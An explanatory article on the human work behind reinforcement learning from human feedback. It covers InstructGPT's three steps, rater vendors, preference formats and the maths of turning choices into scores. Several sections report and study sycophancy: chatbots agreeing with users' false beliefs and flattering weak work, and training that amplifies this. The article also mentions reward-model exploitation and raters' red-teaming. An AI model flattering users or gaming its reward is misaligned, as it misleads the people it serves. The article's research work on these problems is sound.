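# Human labour in reinforcement learning from human feedback: comparing, editing and fact-checking chatbot answers

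## How human judgement enters the training of a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Paid workers compare answers written by the model. A second model learns to predict which answers those workers would prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the first model further. Researchers tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games before they used it to train language models, first to write summaries and then to follow instructions of nearly every kind. It became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

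Companies call the people who do this work labellers, annotators, evaluators, taskers or AI trainers. "Rater" is the simplest word, although these workers also write, rewrite and fact-check answers and draw up scoring criteria.

### What a base model does with a question

A lab (a company that develops language models, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic) starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, most of it from the internet. Given a question, a base model continues the text as a document containing that question might continue, so it may not give an answer.

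In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model made by Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a law on internet gambling, the rights of plant breeders and the calendar of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had RLHF and other further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both outputs contain the right name, but only the second is useful to someone who wanted to know it.

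Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's GPT-3 might not answer but instead write similar requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old (Fortune, 2022). This is a reasonable prediction, since the original request could easily come from a list of similar ones. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from safely doing what a user wants. Customers could get useful work from GPT-3 with carefully built prompts, but OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledged that the model's outputs could also be untruthful or toxic, and attributed this partly to the training objective.

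### The three steps of InstructGPT

OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to make it, which Lambert still teaches as the canonical recipe.

Raters first write ideal answers, known as demonstrations, to a set of prompts, and the base model learns to imitate them. It trains on these examples exactly as it trained on the internet, by predicting the next piece of text. After it has trained on enough questions followed by good answers, the most likely continuation of a question is a good answer.

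InstructGPT's training set held 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. Raters wrote 11,295 of those prompts, and customers supplied the other 1,430. Raters did less writing than the total suggests, because they would often write one instruction ("Give the sentiment for a tweet") with several worked examples, and the researchers then built several training items from it by picking different sets of examples. The demonstrations were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens (words or fragments of words) on the prompts that raters had written.

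Raters had to invent prompts because customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI needed a model that could follow instructions before it could collect many instructions from customers. It trained such a model on the raters' material and offered it to customers in early 2021. OpenAI then drew most of the later prompts from what those customers typed, and showed them an on-screen notice that their text might be used for training.

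A demonstration trains the model to imitate one acceptable answer word by word, but it does not show which of two passable answers is better, or what to avoid. People can also often judge an answer faster than they can write one. In the next step, raters therefore rank several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. Each ranking is split into preference pairs, which record which of two answers the rater preferred. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs. This is a language model altered to output a single number as a score for each answer. It learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores reflects the odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other.

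Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 33,207 training prompts, with four to nine answers to each. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so each prompt produces a lot of data, but raters also have a lot to read. Even at four answers per prompt, they would have read more than 130,000 answers in total, or over 3,300 each if 40 raters shared the work evenly.

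The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,144 customer prompts and no new human labels in this step. Training ran for 256,000 rounds, about eight for each prompt. Nobody had to read the answers, because the reward model, trained on the judgements of a few dozen people, scored them.

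The obvious weakness is that the reward model only predicts what raters would say. If training pushes hard enough on its scores, it will turn up answers that score well for reasons no rater would accept. To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty whenever the model drifted from its state after imitation:

reward = score − 0.02 × log (probability now ÷ probability after imitation)

Both probabilities refer to the same answer. Suppose training has made an answer 1,000 times as likely as it was. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the deduction is about 0.14. The drift is worthwhile only if the score rises by more than that. The zero point of the scale also came from people, because the researchers set it at the average score of the raters' demonstrations.

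Despite the penalty, InstructGPT at first got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in. A lab can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the improved model and training a new reward model on them, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had only been through the imitation stage.

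Many developers have since simplified the training process. Direct preference optimisation, published in 2023, drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the preference pairs. The rater's task is the same, reading two answers and picking one.

### One prompt followed through the pipeline

Human work begins before any training, when a customer, or a rater standing in for one, writes a prompt. The prompt might ask for a summary of a news article, as in the pictures of rating screens published by Ouyang and colleagues. A rater may then write a summary to serve as a demonstration.

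Once the model can produce its own summaries, a rater reads them one at a time. The rater scores each summary from 1 to 7 and answers yes-or-no questions about whether it fails to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, or gives harmful advice. The rater then ranks all the summaries together on a separate screen and may tie those of similar quality. The researchers encouraged ties but left them out of the reward model's training.

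The summaries on the published ranking screen all concern research on parrots, but they contradict one another about what the scientists found. In one, the birds recognise numbers up to six. In another, they can tell apart two noises that differ only in the order of their sounds, and a third is about mimicking speech. Nobody could rank these properly without checking the article, so comparing answers involves some fact-checking. The team also had raters flag hallucinations, which are statements that a model presents as fact but that are false or have no source. For a summary, this meant any detail that was not in the article. Raters judged the language at the same time, since their instructions asked for clear writing without rambling or repetition.

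InstructGPT's three datasets did not use editing, but on other projects a rater corrects a faulty answer instead of just giving it a low rating. The lab can use the corrected answer as a demonstration, or pair it with the original as the preferred answer in a comparison.

Someone also has to decide what "better" means. Ouyang and colleagues wrote instructions that defined helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and kept amending them during the project. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from people who had been told to favour the more helpful answer when the aims conflicted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this difference and explained that doing otherwise in training required hard design decisions, such as when a model should refuse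 a request. Labs have since developed such instructions into rubrics, which are written lists of weighted criteria, often drawn up for a single prompt.

People also supervise the raters. OpenAI's researchers compared candidates' judgements with their own before hiring them, and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. Larger operations give much of this supervision to other paid workers, who review the raters' work.

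### From lab to vendor to rater

The InstructGPT team had about 40 contractors. OpenAI hired some of them as freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, and Scale AI (2022) recruited the rest. Scale AI is a vendor, a company that finds and manages raters for labs. Other vendors include Surge AI, Mercor and GlobalLogic.

Nineteen of the raters answered a voluntary survey. Seventeen of them had a university degree and 14 were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22 per cent each (about four people), followed by Americans at 17 per cent (about three). Ouyang and colleagues fitted a model to the stated preferences of the raters and of the researchers who instructed them, and did not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

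The chain between researchers and workers can be short, as with forty people who share a chat room with the researchers, or much longer. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* traces one from labs such as OpenAI to Scale AI, then to its subsidiary Remotasks, and then to workers in Kenya and elsewhere, who picked up tasks on the Remotasks website. Reporters for The Verge found in 2023 that Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it. Privacy International also distinguishes two kinds of labour. People all over the world do general labelling, the more common kind, for many sorts of AI system. The other kind is expert work, such as doctors labelling medical data or lawyers assessing legal answers.

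Companies were already paying people to make judgements for their software before chatbots. *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) describes how Uber checked its drivers' identities. When a driver's selfie did not match the photograph on file, perhaps because he had shaved off his beard, Uber's software sent both pictures to a company called CrowdFlower. Unknown to the driver and his passenger, a worker in Hyderabad, whom the book calls Ayesha, compared the faces under a time limit. Uber then paid someone else to review her verdict, and if it failed the review, she earned nothing.

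### Microwork and ghost work

Microwork, a common term for this kind of labour, is work split into small tasks that companies hand out and pay for online. The term is usually credited to Leila Janah, who, according to SI Review, founded the non-profit Samasource in 2008 to bring such work to people in poverty. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Digital Job Creation for Youth*, Samasource broke clients' projects, such as tagging images or transcribing audio, into tasks, sent these to partner organisations in countries including Kenya, Haiti and Pakistan, and checked the quality before delivery. In HuffPost's *The Virtual Assembly Line*, Janah likened the method to Henry Ford's way of building cars.

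She may not have been the first to use the word. Word Spy's earliest example of *microwork* comes from Jeff Bezos, who told Amazon's shareholders on 29 May 2008 about "micro work" at one to three cents a time. His example was confirming that two product pages show the same product.

Gray and Suri coined the term "ghost work" for human work that customers take to be automated. They object that such jobs have no settled legal status and that companies often hide them on purpose, but they don't consider on-demand work bad in itself. Ghost work is defined by its invisibility, whereas microwork is defined by the small size of its tasks. A specialist who spends three hours correcting one answer is not doing microwork, but the correction is still ghost work if the user believes the machine produced the answer without human help.

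Rating a chatbot's answer differs from the jobs microwork first became known for, such as labelling images. Gray and Suri describe a worker called Justin who labelled pictures of furniture so that a search engine could learn to recognise a "camelback couch". His instructions were two sentences at most, and he had only seconds to claim the job before somebody else did. Whether the couch has a curved back is a matter of fact, so a client who doubts the label can send the picture to several workers and keep the answer most of them give.

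A 500-word answer about a medicine's side effects may contain twenty claims, nineteen of them correct. It may be accurate but badly organised, or pleasant to read but wrong on the one point that matters. A rater ranking four such answers must read 2,000 words before checking anything, and a rater ranking nine must read 4,500. Raters must also follow detailed instructions. In InstructGPT's final evaluations, they were to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer unless the other was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. That exception did not apply to high-stakes subjects such as medicine or law. A majority vote is also less conclusive here, because two careful raters can disagree without either being mistaken. InstructGPT's trained raters disagreed in roughly a quarter of their comparisons.

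The difference between the two kinds of work is easy to exaggerate. Justin did not know what a camelback couch was when he started, and he spent a great deal of time looking up terms before he could answer. InstructGPT's raters mostly handled short texts. The difference has grown since then because chatbots' answers have become longer and moved into subjects that take training to judge.

By 2026, RLHF is "just one piece" of the training that follows the base model, as Lambert puts it. Labs hire more subject experts than they did in 2022, have them write more rubrics, and leave more of the scoring to other models, a practice known as AI feedback. They still pay people to review answers. In a passage of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card (2026) reproduced by ConductAtlas, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through "data work platforms" to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try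 to make its models misbehave.

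## Comparing answers and building preference datasets

### What a rater does in Project Lily

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies, a project it calls Project Lily. Cox (2026) described the procedure in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* for the news site 404 Media, after seeing instruction guides, Slack channels, users' prompts and the rating system.

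A rater opens a dashboard, picks a task and reads what a ChatGPT user typed, either a single request or a whole conversation. A "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the text, describing what that person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they may live. The dashboard leaves out usernames, but the rater can still see sensitive details.

The rater then summarises what the user seems to want before rating and critiquing a set of ChatGPT's answers to the prompt. Writing the summary first probably helps, because raters can easily like a fluent answer that doesn't do what the user asked. A rater who has just noted that the user wants an email shortened is more likely to notice that a polished new email twice as long doesn't meet the request.

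OpenAI's guide defines an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Raters also check for faults, including "AI-speak", condescending language, emojis and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). The guidelines also bar ChatGPT from posing as a person. It may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

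That last phrase illustrates why OpenAI doesn't leave the matter to raters' taste. Someone who has just described a bereavement might prefer an answer that contains it, and a sympathetic rater might too, but the guidelines rule it out. A rating in Project Lily therefore partly reflects what OpenAI wants as well as what the rater likes. One reviewer complained that the rules keep changing and often clash. Some conflict seems unavoidable when raters have to reward warmth and penalise flattery, since a kind remark about a user's poem could count as either.

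Raters on the project flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, so their ratings mostly cover tone and whether an answer does what the user asked.

Nieman Lab interviewed Partika, a worker who finds jobs through Scale AI's platform Outlier. She works in blocks of about 30 minutes, reviewing real, anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT and rating the answers against a rubric. If a user has asked for a cover letter, she checks that the letter mentions the experience the job description calls for, makes grammatical sense and has the right tone.

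### Anthropic's interface in 2022

In an earlier and influential design, raters wrote the messages as well as judging the replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat window in which Anthropic's raters asked for help with anything that could be done in text. After each message, the rater saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

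The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" meant. They reasoned that human feedback is most useful where people have ready intuitions that are hard to write down as rules. They told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred answers with broken web links.

In a second version of the task, raters tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the *more* harmful of the two replies. This let them pursue an attack to its end, but it also meant that hostile conversations tended to get worse as they went on, while helpful ones improved. The data therefore contained few examples of the model steering a hostile conversation in a better direction. Bai and colleagues believed that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have raters choose the better reply in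 both kinds of conversation. The two aims also conflicted in the reward models. One trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa.

Anthropic collected its comparisons in three batches:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A model that had not been through RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several answers (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
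| RLHF models, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The later batches were necessary because a preference dataset becomes less useful as the chatbot improves. A reward model trained only on clumsy answers can tell them from decent ones, but this is of little use once the chatbot stops writing clumsy answers. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. They suggested that good answers are harder to tell apart, that the dataset held fewer of them, and that two good answers will usually have similar scores.

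Lambert says labs need "on-policy" data, meaning comparisons between answers from the model in training or a closely related one. Labs therefore buy comparisons in instalments. A typical contract runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the lab often discards more of the early batches because the instructions are still being revised. Meta went through 14 such rounds for Llama 2, which it released in 2023. Demonstrations stay useful for longer, since a good answer written by a person is still good when the model changes.

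### Choosing a format

The simplest format is a choice between two answers. It is quick, and raters do not need a common scale. One rater might give an answer six out of seven and another might give it four, but both can still agree that it beats the alternative. However, the choice does not show whether the winner was excellent or just less bad, and Lambert points out that a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. When two answers are nearly identical, a forced choice between them is close to random.

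Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer deals with some of this. Anthropic's raters used an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A scale with an even number of points has no midpoint for a tie, whereas a five-point scale does. Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, has offered a tie button. A tie option means raters don't have to invent a preference, but it can also let them avoid a difficult decision.

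Bai and colleagues used the preference-strength ratings they collected only to discard comparisons at the weakest level. They counted the rest equally, so a slight preference had the same effect on training as an overwhelming one. Lambert reports that other projects also reduce these scales to a plain choice between answers before training the reward model.

Ranking gets more comparisons from each prompt. If a rater puts K answers in order, each can be paired with K − 1 others. Multiplying K by K − 1 counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of distinct pairs is:

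pairs = K × (K − 1) ÷ 2

InstructGPT's raters ranked several answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 pairs from four answers (4 × 3 ÷ 2) and 36 from nine (9 × 8 ÷ 2). They read only nine answers to produce those 36 pairs, whereas 36 separate comparisons, each between two new answers, would mean reading 72.

Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, but these provide less information than 36 independent judgements. A rater who misreads one answer and puts it last instead of first gets eight pairs wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together and treated them as unrelated, their reward model overfitted, learning the quirks of particular answers. They had to process all the pairs from one prompt together. Ranking is also harder work than comparing two answers, because those in the middle of the list often have different faults and are difficult to put in order.

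Separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, tone and usefulness show why an answer did badly. They can also show that every answer to a prompt was poor, which a ranking can't show. However, raters use scales differently, and the same rater may be stricter on some days than on others. Someone also has to decide how many points of tone make up for a point of accuracy. Labs can convert scores into pairs by matching the highest-scoring answer with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, as the UltraFeedback team did for its dataset. According to Lambert, the common practice is to train on relative judgements and keep the scores as supporting information.

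Written critiques, like those in Project Lily, are more informative still but harder to use, because most training methods need a number or a choice. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots, which users press without pay, provide far less information. Each rating applies to a single answer rather than a comparison, but some training methods can use it directly.

For some prompts, a lab can build pairs without a rater. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer prompts a model once with the letter rule and once without it, then uses the first poem as the preferred answer and the second as the rejected one. In mathematics, a lab can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Human comparisons are most useful when no such check exists, but it is also hardest then to tell whether the rater chose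 well.

### Turning choices into scores

A reward model has to give each answer a number, but raters have supplied only choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid of the score difference. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and as A's lead grows the probability approaches 1 without reaching it.

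Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and e^−0.8 is about 0.45. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 0.45), or about 0.69.

Training compares this prediction with the rater's choice. The error, known as the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. The loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37, if the rater picked A, and −ln 0.31, about 1.17, if the rater picked B. Either way, training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the other, and the adjustment is bigger when the model had given that choice a lower probability.

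Disagreement among raters keeps the reward model's scores for two answers from moving apart indefinitely. Suppose three out of four raters prefer A. With a score gap of 0.8, the average loss is about 0.57. Widening the gap to 3 makes the model more confident in A, which lowers the loss for the three raters who chose it but raises the loss for the fourth so much that the average increases to 0.80. The lowest possible average is about 0.56, at a gap of ln 3 (about 1.10), where the predicted odds match the 3-to-1 split.

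The formula therefore measures how consistently raters choose an answer rather than how strongly they prefer it. If nine raters in ten find one answer slightly nicer to read, the gap is ln 9, about 2.20. If three in four reject an answer because it contains a dangerous mistake, and the fourth misses it, the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. The slight preference gets twice the weight of the serious objection. This would not happen if labs used the strength of each preference, but as Anthropic's study showed, they may collect that information without using it.

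A reward model's predictions can be quite reliable. Bai and colleagues tested whether the gap between two answers' scores predicted how often raters chose the higher-scoring one, using comparisons the model had not seen. For a model trained only on helpfulness data, it did so very well. Bai and colleagues warned that this held only for answers like those in the training data, and that it broke down when reinforcement learning pushed towards much higher scores.

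Direct preference optimisation uses the same formula without a separate reward model. In place of a score, it uses the change in the language model's own probability of writing an answer:

score = b × ln (probability now ÷ probability before this training)

The number b controls how far the model moves from where it started. If b is 0.1, a common setting, matching a 3-to-1 split among raters requires the model's odds of writing A rather than B to rise by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. A fairly modest majority among raters thus produces a large change in which answer the model favours, though the change per word is small. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its words, so over a 200-word answer the change is less than 6 per cent per word.

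### How a slight taste becomes flattery

Sycophancy is the best-studied example of raters' preferences carrying over into a model's behaviour. It includes agreeing with false claims, accepting bad premises and praising weak work.

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected from its raters. They labelled the answers for a short list of features, such as whether they matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those features alone. Its predictions were correct in 71.3 per cent of comparisons not used to fit it, almost as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the full text of the same data, which was correct in about 72 per cent.

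All else being equal, including truthfulness, raters tended to prefer the answer that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. This match was consistently among the most predictive features of which answer they chose. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, five leading chatbots of the time were all sycophantic across four kinds of writing task.

This was only a correlation between what raters liked and how chatbots behaved, and it did not explain how a mild preference could produce such a general tendency. Suppose that when a user has a fact wrong, raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the error in 55 per cent of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is a score gap of ln (55 ÷ 45), about 0.20. Suppose also that the model agrees with the user 30 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning.

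If reinforcement learning, with its penalty for drift, ran all the way to its mathematical optimum, it would multiply the probability of each answer by e^(score ÷ penalty weight) and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The weaker the penalty, the more the small gap matters:

| Weight of the penalty | Share of answers that agree with the mistaken user |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% |
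| 1 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 76% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% |

The last row uses the penalty weight from InstructGPT. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and real answers differ in many ways besides whether they agree with the user, so a real chatbot is unlikely to flatter users 99.9 per cent of the time. But the training procedure is not designed to reproduce the raters' nearly even split in this example. It makes higher-scoring answers more likely, and answers that agree always score slightly higher here.

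In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that training increases a model's sycophancy if, among the answers the model already gives, agreeing with the user tends to go with higher reward. They define sycophancy as the average probability that the model endorses the user's view, over prompts in which that view is false. When training pushes the model only weakly towards higher reward, the condition is that agreeing answers score higher on average than answers that correct the user.

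They then trace that gap to the raters. The only pairs that matter are mixed ones, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Their measure is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all mixed pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward favours agreement exactly when this average is above zero.

A few cases in which raters firmly reject flattery can outweigh many in which they mildly like it, so the reward can lean towards correction even when agreeing answers win more often. Suppose there are ten equally likely mixed pairs. In nine of them the agreeing answer wins 60 per cent of the time, and in the tenth, where it is absurd, it wins 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers win 54 per cent of the time overall, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, so the reward leans slightly towards correction.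 The reverse can happen under strong training pressure, when a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can dominate the result.

The starting model also matters. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the score gap that raised agreement from 30 to 76 per cent would raise it from 1 per cent to only about 7. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

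To find out how often publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake, researchers added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenged the chatbot's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

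They also tested whether this lean predicted behaviour. A model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the final answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward leaned towards agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. After full reinforcement learning, the model was more sycophantic overall than before.

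These results make a strong case for the mechanism. However, the researchers instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting answers, so these may differ from what it would write unprompted. Public reward models may also not resemble the ones labs use for their own products. The experiment shows that human preferences can also favour honesty. On most prompts, the reward favoured the correction, and more training pressure would have made the model more honest.

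*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives further reason not to blame raters too broadly. It analysed Anthropic's data again, along with two other collections of human comparisons, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and took account of whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The largest margins often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate, and raters did nothing wrong by preferring agreement in those cases.

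The two 2026 studies fit together fairly well. The human data seem to favour agreement in some areas rather than flattery in general, and training can amplify this local preference even if the rest of the data doesn't share it. If so, sycophancy should be concentrated in certain subjects. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which Willison quotes on his weblog, reports such a pattern. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, but in 38 per cent of those about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. This doesn't prove that raters were the cause, because few claims in those subjects can be checked and users may be asking for comfort.

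The same arithmetic applies to any taste that raters share. Lambert lists preferences for longer answers, certain kinds of formatting and answers that begin well. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an audit framework, applies similar reasoning to biases that come from the rater's state.

Tastes that raters share are also hard to detect from the data alone. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train a chatbot and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. This method is good at detecting when a chatbot exploits accidents in one half of the data. It would not detect sycophancy, because raters who prefer answers that agree with them would have affected both halves.

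### What labs ask raters to do about it

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after users complained on social media that it was too eager to please. A reporter for Fortune (2025) had asked for feedback on an outline and received praise such as "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. Cox notes that lawsuits have since linked flattery by GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to several users' suicides.

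In Project Lily, OpenAI has explicitly told raters to treat sycophancy as a fault. Anthropic's raters in 2022 were given only the general advice about honesty and were not told to penalise agreement. An explicit rule should help when a rater knows an answer is flattering but likes it anyway.

The design of the task may also help reduce sycophancy. Anthropic's raters judged replies to their own messages, so an answer that agreed with the user also agreed with the rater. In Project Lily, the rater reads a stranger's prompt and has less of a stake in it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having the same person write the prompt and judge the answers produces more sycophantic models, but they did not test this. Lambert credits John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, with a similar question, and explains that the older arrangement has lasted because the person typing in a live conversation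 has to choose a reply before they can carry on. OpenAI avoids this by giving raters conversations that have already taken place.

Separating the two roles cannot remove the bias completely, because a rater who does not share the user's belief may still favour the answer that seems kinder to the user. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

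Shapira and colleagues propose changing the training by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example of the 55-to-45 split, a deduction of 0.20 would cancel the gap and keep agreement at its original 30 per cent. They prove that the smallest sufficient deduction changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy. They did not test this method, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and it can be hard to tell a neutral answer from one that accepts the user's premise without saying so.

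Both remedies also depend on somebody knowing that the user is wrong. A rater who shares the user's misconception will judge an answer that repeats it to be correct and helpful, and won't mark it down as flattery. Project Lily's raters flag only obvious mistakes, so they are unlikely to catch this kind of sycophancy.

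## Editing answers and grading their language

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) raises two objections to training writing models on comparisons. If both texts are poor, such as two stiff drafts of a condolence letter, a rater who chooses between them never shows the model a good one. The texts may also differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to know what the rater objected to.

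Labs also pay raters to write demonstrations from scratch or to correct a model's drafts.

### Writing from nothing and repairing a draft

To write a demonstration, the rater has to find the facts, plan the answer, write it and check it. Repairing a draft can be much quicker, depending on what is wrong with it. Fixing one clumsy sentence in a 300-word answer takes a careful read and a minute of typing. A draft that answers the wrong question takes longer than starting from scratch, because the rater has to read it before throwing it away.

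Nvidia's researchers applied this reasoning when they built a large collection of edited answers for *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They did not send editors answers that most raters had found perfectly helpful, since there was little to improve, or not helpful at all, since those needed complete rewriting. Editing makes sense when a model's drafts are mostly good but flawed. GPT-3 often failed to answer the question at all, so OpenAI had to begin with demonstrations.

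Labs once relied heavily on carefully written human answers, Lambert writes, but they needed fewer as models improved. Apart from comparisons, they now mostly want people to supply prompts or work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. For these tasks, experts still write golden answers, which labs use as a standard.

Comparing a draft with its edited version also shows what the rater thought was wrong, because the rater leaves most of the draft unchanged, whereas a demonstration doesn't show which of its words made the answer good.

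An experiment by CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, suggests that training on both versions works better than using only the edited one as a demonstration. Four raters read long answers by a small Llama model, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, following those notes. The researchers trained copies of the model on this material in several ways, and people compared the results:

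| Training data | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Finished rewrites, used as demonstrations | 1377 |
| Ordinary comparisons between two answers | 1465 |
| Pairs of an original and its first repair | 1525 |
| Pairs of an original and its finished rewrite | 1612 |
| Pairs of each repair and the version before it | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, the best method's 169-point lead over ordinary comparisons means it would win about 73 per cent of the time. Imitating the rewrites alone brought no improvement, although 277 examples is very few for that purpose. The human test was also small, with 263 judgements on 40 prompts, and the plausible range for that lead is 4 to 247 points.

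Asking raters to highlight as well as choose between two answers only slightly increased the average time they spent on each pair, from 419 to 455 seconds, probably because they spent most of the time reading. CH-Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid having people do the rewriting, which they consider mentally demanding and hard to do on a large scale.

### The edit step in Llama 3

Meta had its raters compare and edit answers in the same session. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how a rater talked to the system and received two answers to each message, from two different models. The rater chose one and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta then encouraged the rater to improve the chosen answer, either by editing it directly or by telling the model what to fix. For part of its data, Meta therefore had three ranked answers,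 with the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

Suppose a user asks for two sentences telling a neighbour that her recycling bin is blocking the drive:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Draft A | Hello, your recycling bin is blocking my drive. Could you please move it? I trust that this matter will receive your prompt attention. |
| Draft B | SUBJECT: Driveway obstruction. Dear Neighbour, I am writing to bring to your attention an issue concerning the placement of your recycling receptacle. |
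| Edited A | Hello, your recycling bin is blocking my drive. Could you please move it when you have a minute? |

The rater prefers Draft A, which at least makes the request, but it has one sentence too many and ends like a solicitor's letter. The edit fixes both faults. Three ranked answers give three preference pairs:

| Preferred | Rejected | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Edited A | Draft A | The ending |
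| Draft A | Draft B | Tone, layout, and whether the note asks for anything |
| Edited A | Draft B | All of the above |

The result for Edited A against Draft B follows from the other two pairs, although nobody compared those two answers directly. One short edit therefore yields three comparisons instead of one.

Edited A and Draft A form the most precise pair because they share their first 13 words. In direct preference optimisation, those words add the same amount to both scores and cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so training acts only on what follows "move it". Draft A and Draft B differ from the first word, so no part of their scores cancels in this way.

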